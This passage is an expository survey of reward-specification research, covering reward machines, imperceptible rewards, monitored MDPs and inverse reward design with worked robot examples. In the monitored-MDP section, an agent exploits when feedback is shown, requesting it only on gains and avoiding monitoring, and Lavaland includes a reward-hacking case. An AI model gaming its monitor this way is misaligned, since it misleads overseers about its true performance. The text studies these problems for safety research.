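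On the grid, the learner found a machine that gave the correct reward on every run that could occur, and the policy was optimal. In the continuous version, the learned limits were slightly wrong, for example 4.99995 instead of 5 and 6.0005 instead of 6, so the reward was wrong in thin strips. The theorem guarantees an equivalent machine if the learner sees every possible sequence of states infinitely often, which is impossible in a continuous space. The policy in the continuous version was good but not optimal. The errors in the reward are probably not the main reason, because the same kind of neural network also fell short of optimal when it had the true machine.

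Another option is to use a language model to turn a task description into a reward machine, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge which labels apply to each camera image. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) present this method in *RM-VLM*. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. However, Parac and colleagues used the expert-written machines in the training experiments, so the success rates measure how well the image labels work and do not include errors in translating the task description.

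They also tested whether the vision-language model could estimate progress without a machine. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle, and the model received the images in shuffled order. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when the researchers changed the game so that visited objects turned yellow. It was 0.99 when they used labels to split each run at the triangle and estimated progress separately in each part. The model could judge the images well enough once the colours or labels showed whether the triangle had been reached.

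### When the labels may be wrong

Suppose the robot's camera detects 90% of the times the robot fills its cup, but also reports a full cup on 5% of the steps when nothing has happened. If the robot accepts one false report, it will carry an empty cup to the office and record a reward that Alice would not have given.

Parac and colleagues instead keep a probability for each machine state. If a robot with an empty cup fills it on one step in ten, a report of a full cup is right with probability

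0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3

The training reward is the change in the expected total reward. If the next image clearly shows the office, the robot gets a reward of 2/3. The method also accounts for which events are possible at each stage. If the kitchen is locked and the machine state records this, the chance of filling the cup is zero, so the same report doesn't change the expected total reward.

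The table gives the success rates for five of their twelve tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Best method without a machine | Machine, labels accepted as true | Machine, with probabilities | Machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
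| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Collect three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

On the task of opening the drawer and window, a machine that treated its labels as correct did worse than no machine, because a wrong label moves the machine to the wrong stage and every later reward then depends on the mistake. Keeping probabilities instead solved this problem. It helped almost as much on the closing and locking task, but the success rate stayed far below the 0.97 achieved with true labels. Only that task required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did least reliably. On the task with balls and boxes, the success rate was only 0.58 with true labels, so most of the failures had a cause other than wrong labels.

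In a further test, 2% of the labels in two of the grid tasks were deliberately flipped. The method with probabilities still succeeded 79% and 85% of the time, against 55% and 70% for the method that accepted every label. But the probabilities depend on knowing how often the labels are wrong. Parac and colleagues estimated this by comparing some of the labels with the truth, so someone still has to label a few runs correctly. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the harder problem in which the reward machine is also unknown.

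### When the rewards, labels and machine states are all hidden

Shehab and colleagues study an observer who sees no rewards, labels or machine states. The observer knows how the environment works, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the probability that an expert chooses each action after each history. The expert is optimal for the hidden reward plus a bonus for randomness.

If the expert usually turns towards the kitchen at the start of a run but towards the office when it returns to the hall, the machine must be in different states on the two occasions. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a logic solver searches for labels and transitions that satisfy all the constraints.

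According to the main theorem, histories of length |S| × k² are enough when the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most k states. Longer histories cannot rule out any more candidates. For the coffee task with k = 2, this length is 3 × 4 = 12.

When the true machine and a wrong candidate run side by side, there are at most |S| × k × k combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate machine state. Any history longer than this must visit some combination twice, and removing the steps between the two visits leaves both machines in the same final states. So if two long histories expose an error in the candidate, two short ones expose the same error.

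More than one machine may remain under the theorem. If two machines lead the expert to behave identically after every history, we can't tell them apart by watching the expert, however long we watch. For example, a machine could record whether the robot's first step was to the left and never use this information. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the machine with the fewest states. They infer only the labels and transitions, and leave the reward numbers to earlier methods, which find one set that fits.

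In experiments on a grid of 16 squares, the observer recovered all of the hidden structure except the names of the labels and machine states. One task was to patrol four areas in order. For its four-state machine, the theorem specifies histories of length 256, but length 9 was enough. Even so, this produced about 414 million pairs of histories, which took 25 gigabytes to store. A second version of the method chose pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly, so that each answer could eliminate about half of them. With its larger sample of candidates, this version found the right structure in 96.6% of 30 trials and needed only 0.15 gigabytes.

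Shehab and colleagues present this as a foundation for later work, which seems right. A real observer would have to estimate the expert's probabilities from a limited number of runs, and a small error could look like a change in behaviour. The result also covers only memory that the task requires. An agent may instead need memory because it cannot see the state of the world, and behaviour alone may not show which reason applies.

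### If the reward may depend on the complete history

A designer could avoid all these difficulties by letting the reward depend on everything that has happened. The earlier ±1 recipe then works with histories instead of states. It rewards the agent for doing what a chosen policy would do after each history, which can make any deterministic policy optimal, however much memory it uses.

If any function of the complete history counts as a reward function, then one reward function makes it optimal for a robot to water a plant on day *n* if the *n*th binary digit of π is 1, and another makes it optimal for a robot to always walk into walls. Saying that a robot's behaviour "has a reward function" therefore does not distinguish it from any other deterministic behaviour.

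The claim also gives no way to predict what the robot will do next. Suppose Alice has watched the robot deliver coffee on 100 mornings. One complete-history reward function rewards delivering coffee every morning, and another rewards delivering it on the first 100 mornings and pouring it on the floor on the 101st. The behaviour Alice has seen is optimal under both, and she could write a similar reward function for anything else the robot might do next.

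As with the state-based recipe, the designer must already know the right actions, but here they must know them after every history. With only two actions and 20 steps, there are already more than a million action sequences. Abel and colleagues exclude history-based rewards from their study partly because there are so many histories that it is unclear whether an agent could learn such rewards in general.

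Even a reward that depends on the complete history cannot express every task. Suppose a run lasts one day and a coin toss decides which of the two plants the robot tends. The owner again accepts π12 and π21 but not π11 or π22. Each run involves only one plant, so its history never includes what the robot would have done with the other. The values of the two acceptable policies again add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so no reward function can express this task either.

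### Restrictions that give the claim content

If the reward must come from a machine with at most k states, a behaviour may have no reward function. The coffee delivery needs a machine with two states. No value of k is enough for the robot that follows the digits of π, if its behaviour has to be the only optimal one. The product of the plant and the machine has finitely many states, so it has an optimal policy that needs no further memory. In a world without chance, that policy must eventually repeat itself, which the digits of π never do. Limiting the memory also makes the evidence finite. The theorem of Shehab and colleagues needs a value for k, and without one there is no length beyond which histories stop mattering.

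A high limit on the number of states excludes little, though. A machine with about a hundred states can count Alice's mornings and reward pouring the coffee on the floor on the 101st. This is a reason to also prefer simple machines, as the learning methods above do by searching for the smallest one that fits. The machine for the coffee task has five lines. In an office with 165 squares, its policy has 330 entries, one for each combination of square and machine state. A short reward that accounts for a long table of behaviour explains something about that behaviour, while the ±1 recipe is as long as the table.

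The labels have to be simple too. If one label means "the robot has just done what the policy prescribes", a machine with a single state can reward any behaviour. Krug and Neider raise a related objection to an earlier kind of symbolic reward machine, whose conditions and rewards could depend on the whole trajectory. They point out that a suitable reward function of that kind makes the machine unnecessary.

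We can also require the reward to work in more than one environment. If Alice moves to a flat where the kitchen and the office have swapped places, the ±1 reward for the old moves now favours walking straight into the office with an empty cup. The five-line machine still rewards only coffee followed by the office, as long as the labels move with the rooms. This requirement can't always be met either, because a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of two environments but none that suits both. But anyone who claims that the five-line machine describes the robot's reward, and that the robot is good at maximising it, must predict that the robot will learn to visit the kitchen first in the new flat, and Alice can check that prediction.

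## An agent that cannot see its own reward

Alice helps pay for a community garden across town, and her robot now waters it by remote control. The control panel has two unlabelled switches, one that sends water to the garden and one that sends it down a drain. Each day the robot presses one of them. The true reward is 1 if the garden gets water and 0 if it doesn't, but the robot is never shown the reward, never sees the garden and never hears from anyone who has.

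*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) is about agents that pursue goals they don't perceive. Its introductory example is a donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa and may never see the result. The paper's first formal example has the same structure as the two switches, and it shows that an agent can be unable to learn what to do even when every mistake can be reversed.

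Suppose the robot considers both wirings equally likely. It expects a reward of 1/2 whichever switch it presses, and it never learns anything that would change this. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 5. A robot that knew the wiring would get a reward of 1 every day, for a return of 10. (Kosoy's version starts with a round that gives a reward of 1/2 whatever the agent does, which lowers the 10 to 9.5.) The reward is Markov and very simple, but the robot has no evidence to learn it from.

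### Averaging the reward over beliefs

The robot can at least compute an average of the true reward over its beliefs. If b(s) is the probability it assigns to the hidden state s, the belief-averaged reward is

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

Here the hidden state is the wiring, and each switch has an averaged reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Averaging leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. Let h be everything the robot has done and observed so far. The beliefs b are the probabilities of the hidden states given h, and the robot chooses its action using only h and perhaps a coin toss. So r(b, a) is the expected true reward given h and a, and averaging over all possible histories gives

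E[r(b, a)] = E[ E[r(s, a) | h, a] ] = E[r(s, a)]

This holds on every day, so it also holds for the discounted sum.

The averaged reward also gives the robot a reason to look for evidence. Suppose it can spend its first day travelling to the garden to see which switch works, earning nothing that day. It then knows the wiring, so the averaged reward for the right switch rises to 1, and the robot's return is 0 + 9 = 9 instead of 5.

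Kosoy's objection is that averaging hides what the robot loses through ignorance. The usual measure of this loss is regret, which compares the agent with one that knows the true environment from the start:

regret per day = (1 − γ) · (return of the informed agent − return of this agent)

Both returns are averages over the environments that the agent considers possible. Here, a reward is learnable if the agent can make its regret approach 0 as γ approaches 1, so that a long future gives it time to make up for the reward it loses while learning. Without the trip, the robot's regret is 1/2 at every γ. With the trip, it is 1 − γ, which approaches 0, so the same reward becomes learnable.

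If we measure regret with the averaged reward, it is 0 in both cases. Without the trip, even an informed agent gets only 1/2 a day, because the averaged reward is calculated from the beliefs of a robot that doesn't know the wiring. With the trip, the informed agent also has to visit the garden before the averaged reward will rise, so it earns the same 9. The averaged reward therefore works for choosing between policies, but we can't use it to tell whether the robot is in a situation where learning is possible. Kosoy adds that it is a more complicated function than the original reward, so a general-purpose algorithm may need much more computation to optimise it.

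### Rewards for what the agent could observe

The two outcomes of pressing a switch have different rewards, but the robot could never observe any difference between them. Kosoy compares caring about this difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no effect on the rest of the world. Caring about malaria in Africa is different because a donor with doubts could travel there and check.

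To fix this, she attaches rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies, for every course of action the agent might take, the probabilities of the observations that would follow. Two hidden states with the same probabilities for every course of action count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward. Without the trip, "the garden got water" and "the drain got water" are one instrumental state, so the reward Alice wants is not allowed. This rule identifies Alice's reward as one that no agent in the robot's position could learn, though it doesn't get the garden watered.

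Kosoy also requires the reward to be affine and continuous. Suppose the robot receives a plant in an opaque pot and can test it in one of two ways. It can push in a probe, which reads "moist" with probability p, or pull the plant up, which reveals healthy roots with probability q. Each test disturbs the plant too much for the other to be useful. If nothing after the first test matters, the instrumental state is the pair (p, q).

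An affine reward gives a mixture of two states the average of their rewards. The reward p × q, for example, is not affine. Under it, a plant that passes either test for certain is worth 1 and a plant that fails either test for certain is worth 0, so a coin toss between the two is worth 1/2 on average. A single plant with p = q = 1/2 is worth only 1/4, yet no test could tell it from the coin toss. An allowed reward has to be a constant plus multiples of p and q, such as

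R = 0.25p + 0.75q

Continuity limits the influence of the distant future. If two instrumental states give the same probabilities for the first n steps, the difference between their rewards must shrink towards 0 as n grows. The probability that the plant will ever flower fails this requirement, because the first flower could come after any number of steps.

### An experiment for every allowed reward

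Kosoy proves that a reward meets these requirements exactly when an agent can test it. For every continuous, affine reward, there is an experiment that ends with probability 1, and a way to score its results, such that the expected score equals the reward of the state where the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment with bounded scores defines a continuous, affine reward.

The robot uses the probe on the plant with probability 0.25 and pulls the plant up with probability 0.75. It scores 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the expected score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the plant's reward. The robot therefore estimates a reward that depends on both tests while doing only one of them on the plant.

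The proof extends this idea to rewards that depend on infinitely many future steps. It writes the reward as an approximation based on the first few steps, plus corrections that depend on more and more steps. Continuity lets the corrections be chosen so that their sizes add up to less than 1. The agent picks one of these terms at random, with larger terms more likely, and runs the experiment for that term alone, with the score scaled up to compensate. Long experiments are possible but rare. Because a correction can be negative, the scores range from −2 to 2 even though the reward lies between 0 and 1.

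An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The plant's reward is 0.5, but the robot always scores it 0 or 1, so the robot would need many similar plants to get a good average. The experiment may also ruin the thing being measured. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter reveals the metal but also starts the machinery, which spoils the shapes, so the agent must leave its paperclips out of sight most of the time.

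Kosoy also allows a wider class of rewards that depend on both the agent's past observations and the instrumental state. Without further restrictions, these rewards can make any policy optimal, as complete-history rewards can, so she studies the narrower class.

### Sorting balls by weight

An experiment that estimates the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn to act well, so Kosoy also proves a bound on regret. She gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the position, colour and size of every ball but doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier. Whether an arrangement is right depends on which kind is heavier, so the robot can't see its reward even though it sees the complete state. It can find out which kind is heavier by testing a ball's weight.

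The bound assumes finitely many states, all of them visible, and finitely many actions. The agent has prior beliefs about the transition probabilities, and it knows how the reward depends on them. For each state it has an experiment that estimates the reward, and the expected length of these experiments is at most t. Finally, no mistake is irreversible. In technical terms, the difference in total value between the best and worst starting states, τ, must stay finite as γ approaches 1. The agent can then keep its regret per round, as γ approaches 1, below a constant times

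∛[ (τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]

D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The expression approaches 0, so the reward is learnable.

The agent does this with a modified form of posterior sampling. In the standard method, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates its beliefs and draws again. In Kosoy's version, the agent also runs the experiment for its current state between these periods.

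The interludes slow learning down. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. If the number of future rounds that matter grows from about 100 to about a million, the square-root bound falls by a factor of 58 and the cube-root bound by a factor of only 15. A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose n rounds matter and the agent runs one test every T rounds. The tests take up about 1/T of its time, and n/T tests leave an error of about √(T/n) in its estimate of the reward. These two losses are equal when T is the cube root of n, and each is then about 1/∛n.

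The result is about the long run. Kosoy points out that the proof contains another term, which vanishes faster but depends on how varied the possible transition probabilities are. This term might matter more in a realistic model. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that can't see the state, a case she leaves for later work.

### Death and self-sacrifice

The assumption that every mistake is reversible excludes the agent's own destruction. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its body. This may be the right thing to do, but it is hard to represent with instrumental states. The theory assumes an endless series of observations, so one option is to add a special observation that the robot receives forever after its death. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward, whether or not the person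 survives.

Another option is to treat the dead robot as a "ghost" that still observes the world but can't affect it. This lets the reward depend on the person's fate, but Kosoy considers it too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. Attaching different rewards to deaths that look identical would also work, but it would bring back the unlearnable rewards of the first example.

The approach she finds most promising gives the agent an external adviser, whom it consults about irreversible actions. The reward after death could then be anything the adviser's choices reveal, but the reward during life would still have to be testable, using tests known to be safe. She expects a regret bound to hold for such an agent but doesn't prove one. She also suggests that if the adviser would choose to shut the agent down, the agent would help.

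Even for agents that never face such choices, the designer has to define an instrumental reward for every possible environment, but normally has one model of the world in mind. Kosoy discusses several ways to extend a reward from one model to all the others, such as choosing the simplest extension, but doesn't settle on any.

### A monitor that decides what the agent sees

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more practical problem. A household robot gets feedback from its owner or from sensors, but the owner is sometimes out and the sensors don't cover every room. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody corrects it, but the spill is just as bad.

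A monitored MDP represents this with two linked processes. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, such as "owner at home", its own actions, such as asking for feedback, and its own rewards, which are often negative. The agent sees the states of both processes and should maximise the sum of the two rewards, including environment rewards that it doesn't see. This total doesn't depend on what the monitor shows, so an optimal policy always exists, although the agent may not be able to find it.

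An agent that counts a missing reward as 0 can mistake a loss for a gain. In an example with three locations, A, B and C, moving from B to A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2, while a round trip between B and C gives 0 in total. The agent sees a reward only if it asks, and asking carries no penalty. It can move to A without asking, ask on the way back, and record a gain of 2 for a round trip whose true total is −8.

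Parisi and colleagues prove that some algorithm will learn an optimal policy if three conditions hold:

- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- For every action in every environment state, there is some situation in which the monitor shows the reward.
- The monitor never shows a false reward.

The algorithm in their proof keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each environment state, and uses this average when the reward is missing. The average does not depend on the monitor's state, so what the robot learns about spills while the owner is at home also applies while she is out.

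The paper compares this algorithm with four others on grids of nine squares. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, some squares subtract 10, and each step of monitoring subtracts 0.2. In the first two grids, the agent asks for monitoring directly. In the third, it has to walk to a button that switches monitoring on and off.

| What the agent does about missing rewards | Goal only | Goal and penalties | Penalties and button |
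|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as 0 | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Learns nothing from those steps | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Learns environment and monitor values separately and maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
| Learns them separately and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
| Fills them in with the average of past rewards | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

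The agent that counted missing rewards as 0 walked across the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for feedback only where it expected a positive reward. The agent that ignored steps with missing rewards never learned how to act unmonitored, so it kept asking for feedback, which reduced its reward. The third method failed in one corner of the button grid, where the sum of its two sets of values was highest for walking into a wall. One set was highest for the safe route, and the other for crossing a penalty square to end the run and avoid further monitoring penalties.

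All three grids satisfy the conditions of the proof, so the last method was expected to succeed, as the theorem predicts. The experiment is more informative about the simpler methods, which failed even in worlds this small. It also showed how much missing rewards can slow learning. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that saw every reward learned up to twice as fast.

### Paying for a button that the best policy never uses

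The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying everything, but an agent that explores badly may never see the rewards it needs. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to go straight to the large coin without pressing the button, because the agent earns the coin's reward even when it can't see it.

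Many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is disappointing. In the corridor, an optimistic agent assumes that both coins are excellent and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin again. Pressing the button would correct the estimate, but the agent knows that pressing it lowers its reward and expects no benefit in return. Posterior sampling can fail for the same reason, if pressing the button is a mistake under every hypothesis the agent might draw. Kosoy's interludes avoid this problem because the agent runs its experiments on a schedule, even when the current hypothesis gives it no reason to.

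Parisi and colleagues also separate exploration from the pursuit of reward. At each step t, their agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If log(t)/N is above a threshold, where N is the number of times it has tried that combination, the agent goes to that state to try that action. Otherwise, it follows the best policy it has found so far. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has tried any combination fewer than 7 times, and at step 1,000,000 if it has tried any fewer than 14 times. Exploration therefore never stops but takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

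To reach its targets quickly, the agent learns a separate route-finding policy for each combination of state and action. It trains these policies with a reward of 1 for arriving at the target. The agent can always see this reward, so missing environment rewards can't distort the training. This method takes a lot of memory, because with 1,000 combinations the agent needs a million estimates, one for each pairing of a combination with a target.

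The method was tested on several small environments with five kinds of monitor, and each test was repeated 100 times. It was the only method to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Pure optimism was best when all rewards were visible and nothing was random, but it often settled on a worse policy when the monitor randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time.

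### Assuming the worst

Some rewards may never become visible, for example because no sensor covers the cellar. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a monitored MDP solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent can't rule out, and unsolvable otherwise. They call an unsolvable one hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of those reward functions. Without a trip to the garden, Alice's robot has an unsolvable problem, because no policy is optimal under both wirings.

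*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) states that a single reward that is never observable makes the problem unsolvable. This claim is too strong under the definition above. If the agent can already earn the highest possible reward at every step, an unseen reward elsewhere can't be higher, so the agent doesn't need to know it.

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues use a minimax criterion. They set every reward that the agent can never observe to the lowest possible value, then look for the best policy in the resulting environment. In their example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see what it got on the third path. Under this criterion, the agent should take the gold, even if the third path actually leads to the treasure.

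The criterion doesn't help Alice's robot choose a policy, because it sets the reward for both switches to 0 and so makes every policy equally good. This ignores the robot's knowledge that exactly one switch works. A robot that tosses a coin every day to choose a switch can expect to water the garden half the time under either wiring, while one that always presses the same switch may never water it.

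An agent that follows the criterion also has to work out which rewards can never be observed. If it assumes the worst too early, it will avoid places where the monitor would eventually have revealed a high reward. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent looks for rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about those rewards and is optimistic about everything else it is unsure of. In the practical version of the algorithm, the number of observe episodes grows only logarithmically.

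How long the agent must search depends on ρ, the smallest non-zero probability that the monitor shows a reward. If ρ is 5%, an agent that tries an action 60 times can still have a 4.6% chance of never seeing that action's reward. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the minimax policy is at most proportional to 1/ρ if other quantities are fixed. They also show, in a simpler setting, that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

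The main test was a grid with a treasure, a snake, a monitoring button and several squares whose rewards were never visible. The new algorithm found the minimax policy even when the monitor showed only 5% of rewards. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given a model of the monitor in advance. The earlier exploration method kept visiting the squares whose rewards were never visible, because its initial estimates of those rewards were random and no observation ever corrected them. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

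The grid comparison somewhat favours pessimism. The hidden squares carried a penalty of 10, the worst possible value, so assuming the worst was correct. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier method would eventually find the right policy if it started with pessimistic guesses, so part of its failure came from its starting values.

### Guessing from similar cases

If sensors cover only half of a room, a plant-watering robot that assumes the worst about the other half will stay out of it and let the plants there die. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested an alternative in simulation. They trained a neural network to predict rewards from what the robot saw in the monitored half, and used the network's predictions wherever rewards were missing. The robot learned to water the plants in both halves almost equally well, although the problem is formally unsolvable.

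The network succeeded because plants in the two halves looked alike and needed the same care, but the robot could not have detected an exception from what it observed. When the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering them carried a penalty, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it had never received feedback about them.

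To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks that started from different random values. The networks' outputs tend to be similar for familiar plants but not for strange ones. The training method repeatedly draws ten networks and improves the policy using the average of the five most pessimistic. The most cautious version uses only the most pessimistic of the ten.

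In this test, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. The original robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. The robot sees each type of plant as a three-digit binary code, and this type's code was the cactus code with every digit flipped, so the network may have treated it as especially worth watering. The cautious robots watered this type about a fifth as often as the original robot did, and watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

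This caution depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 wrongly predict that watering an unfamiliar plant is good, the robot will water it even when it follows the most pessimistic prediction. The test also doesn't show whether avoiding the unfamiliar plants was right. Some might have needed water, and the robot would have let those dry out.

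## A navigation robot whose designer left out lava

Unlike a reward that an unreliable monitor fails to show, something the designer forgot leaves no gap that the robot can detect. The reward function still gives a number for every square the robot might enter, and a weight of 0 that the designer chose looks the same as a weight of 0 for something she never considered.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and writes a reward that works there. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so when the robot later encounters lava, it drives through it on the way to the target.

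Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the designer's reward as evidence about what she wants, but only in the environments she had in mind. On a map without lava, a reward with a huge penalty for lava and a reward with none produce the same behaviour. The designer could have written either, so the robot should not infer from her choice how she feels about lava.

### Turning a proxy into evidence

IRD describes a trajectory by its features φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ. Let φ̃ be the average features of a robot that follows the proxy w̃ in the training environment. The designer is then likely to write a proxy in so far as it leads to truly good behaviour in that environment:

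P(w̃ given w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

A larger β means a more competent designer. The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. The robot multiplies this likelihood by the prior probability of w and rescales the result to get its posterior beliefs about the true weights.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target.

| Route | Steps | Grass squares | Lava squares |
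|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Along the path | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The designer writes −1 for each step, −3 for each grass square and 0 for lava. The lawn scores −10 and the path −6, so the robot takes the path. Let β be 1, let the true weight of a step be −1, and suppose half of all possible proxies lead to each route. The probability that the designer writes a proxy that leads to the path is then

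e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−4 + 2g))

where g is the true weight of grass. This is 98% if g is −3 and 12% if g is 0, so her proxy is good evidence that she dislikes driving on grass. The weight of lava does not appear, because both routes cross zero lava squares. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior, as long as the prior treats it as independent of the other weights.

The proxy affects the formula only through the behaviour it produces in training. If a designer foresees lava and writes −10 for it, but none of her training maps contain any, an IRD robot learns nothing from that −10.

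The constant Z(w) stops the robot from favouring candidate rewards just because they give every route a high score. Without it, a candidate reward with a bonus of 100 for reaching the target would look e^100 times as likely as the same reward without the bonus, even though both routes reach the target and would earn the bonus.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of proxies, works out the behaviour each produces, and adds up their terms. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. This treats the designer as if she had given β demonstrations with features φ̃, so a robot that trusts her more acts as if it had seen more demonstrations. With two routes and β = 1, both approximations give the same posterior.

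### Why the robot goes round the lava

On a new map, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, and the detour takes 6 steps. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so if the robot maximises expected reward, it values the short route at −4 and the detour at −6, and drives into the lava. As with the two garden switches, its uncertainty makes no difference because only the average affects its choice.

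Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner. It draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory that does best under the least favourable weights in the sample. The short route's worst case is −14, so the robot takes the detour. With this prior, the robot avoids lava only because its planner is risk-averse. With a more pessimistic prior, one whose average penalty for unfamiliar ground was more than 2 per square, an ordinary planner would also take the detour.

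A cautious robot's choice also depends on what it compares each route with. If it compares every route with the one through the lava, that route scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while the detour scores −12 in the worst case, where lava is worth 10. The robot therefore drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from training. Compared with the training path of 6 steps, the detour scores 0 and the lava route scores −8 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

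### Four versions of Lavaland

The experiments use grid maps. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

| Version | What the proxy is based on | What changes on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava starts to matter |
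| Reward hacking | Two sensors that both recognise dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | A linear function of 50 numbers per square | The function gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | A program that sorts squares into dirt, grass and target | The program has to put lava in one of these classes |

In the last two versions, the robot has no indicator for lava. The 50 numbers follow a different distribution for each terrain. The designer wants rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the robot uses raw observations, she fits a linear function to 1,000 examples of the known terrains.

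IRD with risk-averse planning avoided lava reliably in the first two versions and did about as well with raw observations. The raw-observation result is the most interesting, because nobody had defined lava for the robot. Many linear functions of the 50 numbers give similar rewards for dirt, grass and target but different rewards for lava, and the planner avoids squares where the rewards differ. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier may label a lava square as a target before any reward function is applied, and the robot also has to make its inferences from the classifier's output.

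The experiments compared the robot with one that took the proxy literally, and they measured only contact with lava. A robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar square would also have done very well, so the experiments don't show what the robot loses by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner through a preliminary comparison on the first two versions, so the results for those versions may look slightly better than they should.

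### When IRD's premises fail

IRD can recover the true reward only if the candidates include it. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would rank the terrains correctly. The candidates also exclude any reward that depends on past events, like the one for delivering coffee, unless a feature records those events.

A robot may not detect that the true reward is missing from its candidates. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues ran the inference with linear candidates when the true reward was quadratic. The robot became confident about the reward but still chose badly in new environments.

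The robot must also know which map the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she tested her proxy on the map with the lava, where the proxy leads through the lava, this suggests to the robot that she doesn't object to lava. In the example, the probability that lava has a weight of −10 falls from one third to about 1 in 5,600. A planner that draws 1,000 samples would most likely miss that weight, so planning cautiously would not help.

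The formula treats the designer's mistakes as random. If a designer always underrates the same kind of harm, the mistake is systematic, and the robot would interpret it as a preference. An evaluator with a limited view can also make such mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work.

### Asking about second-best options

A risk-averse robot also misses good things, as do the agents that assume the worst about rewards they can't see. It would go round a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and Mindermann and colleagues develop a way to choose those questions.

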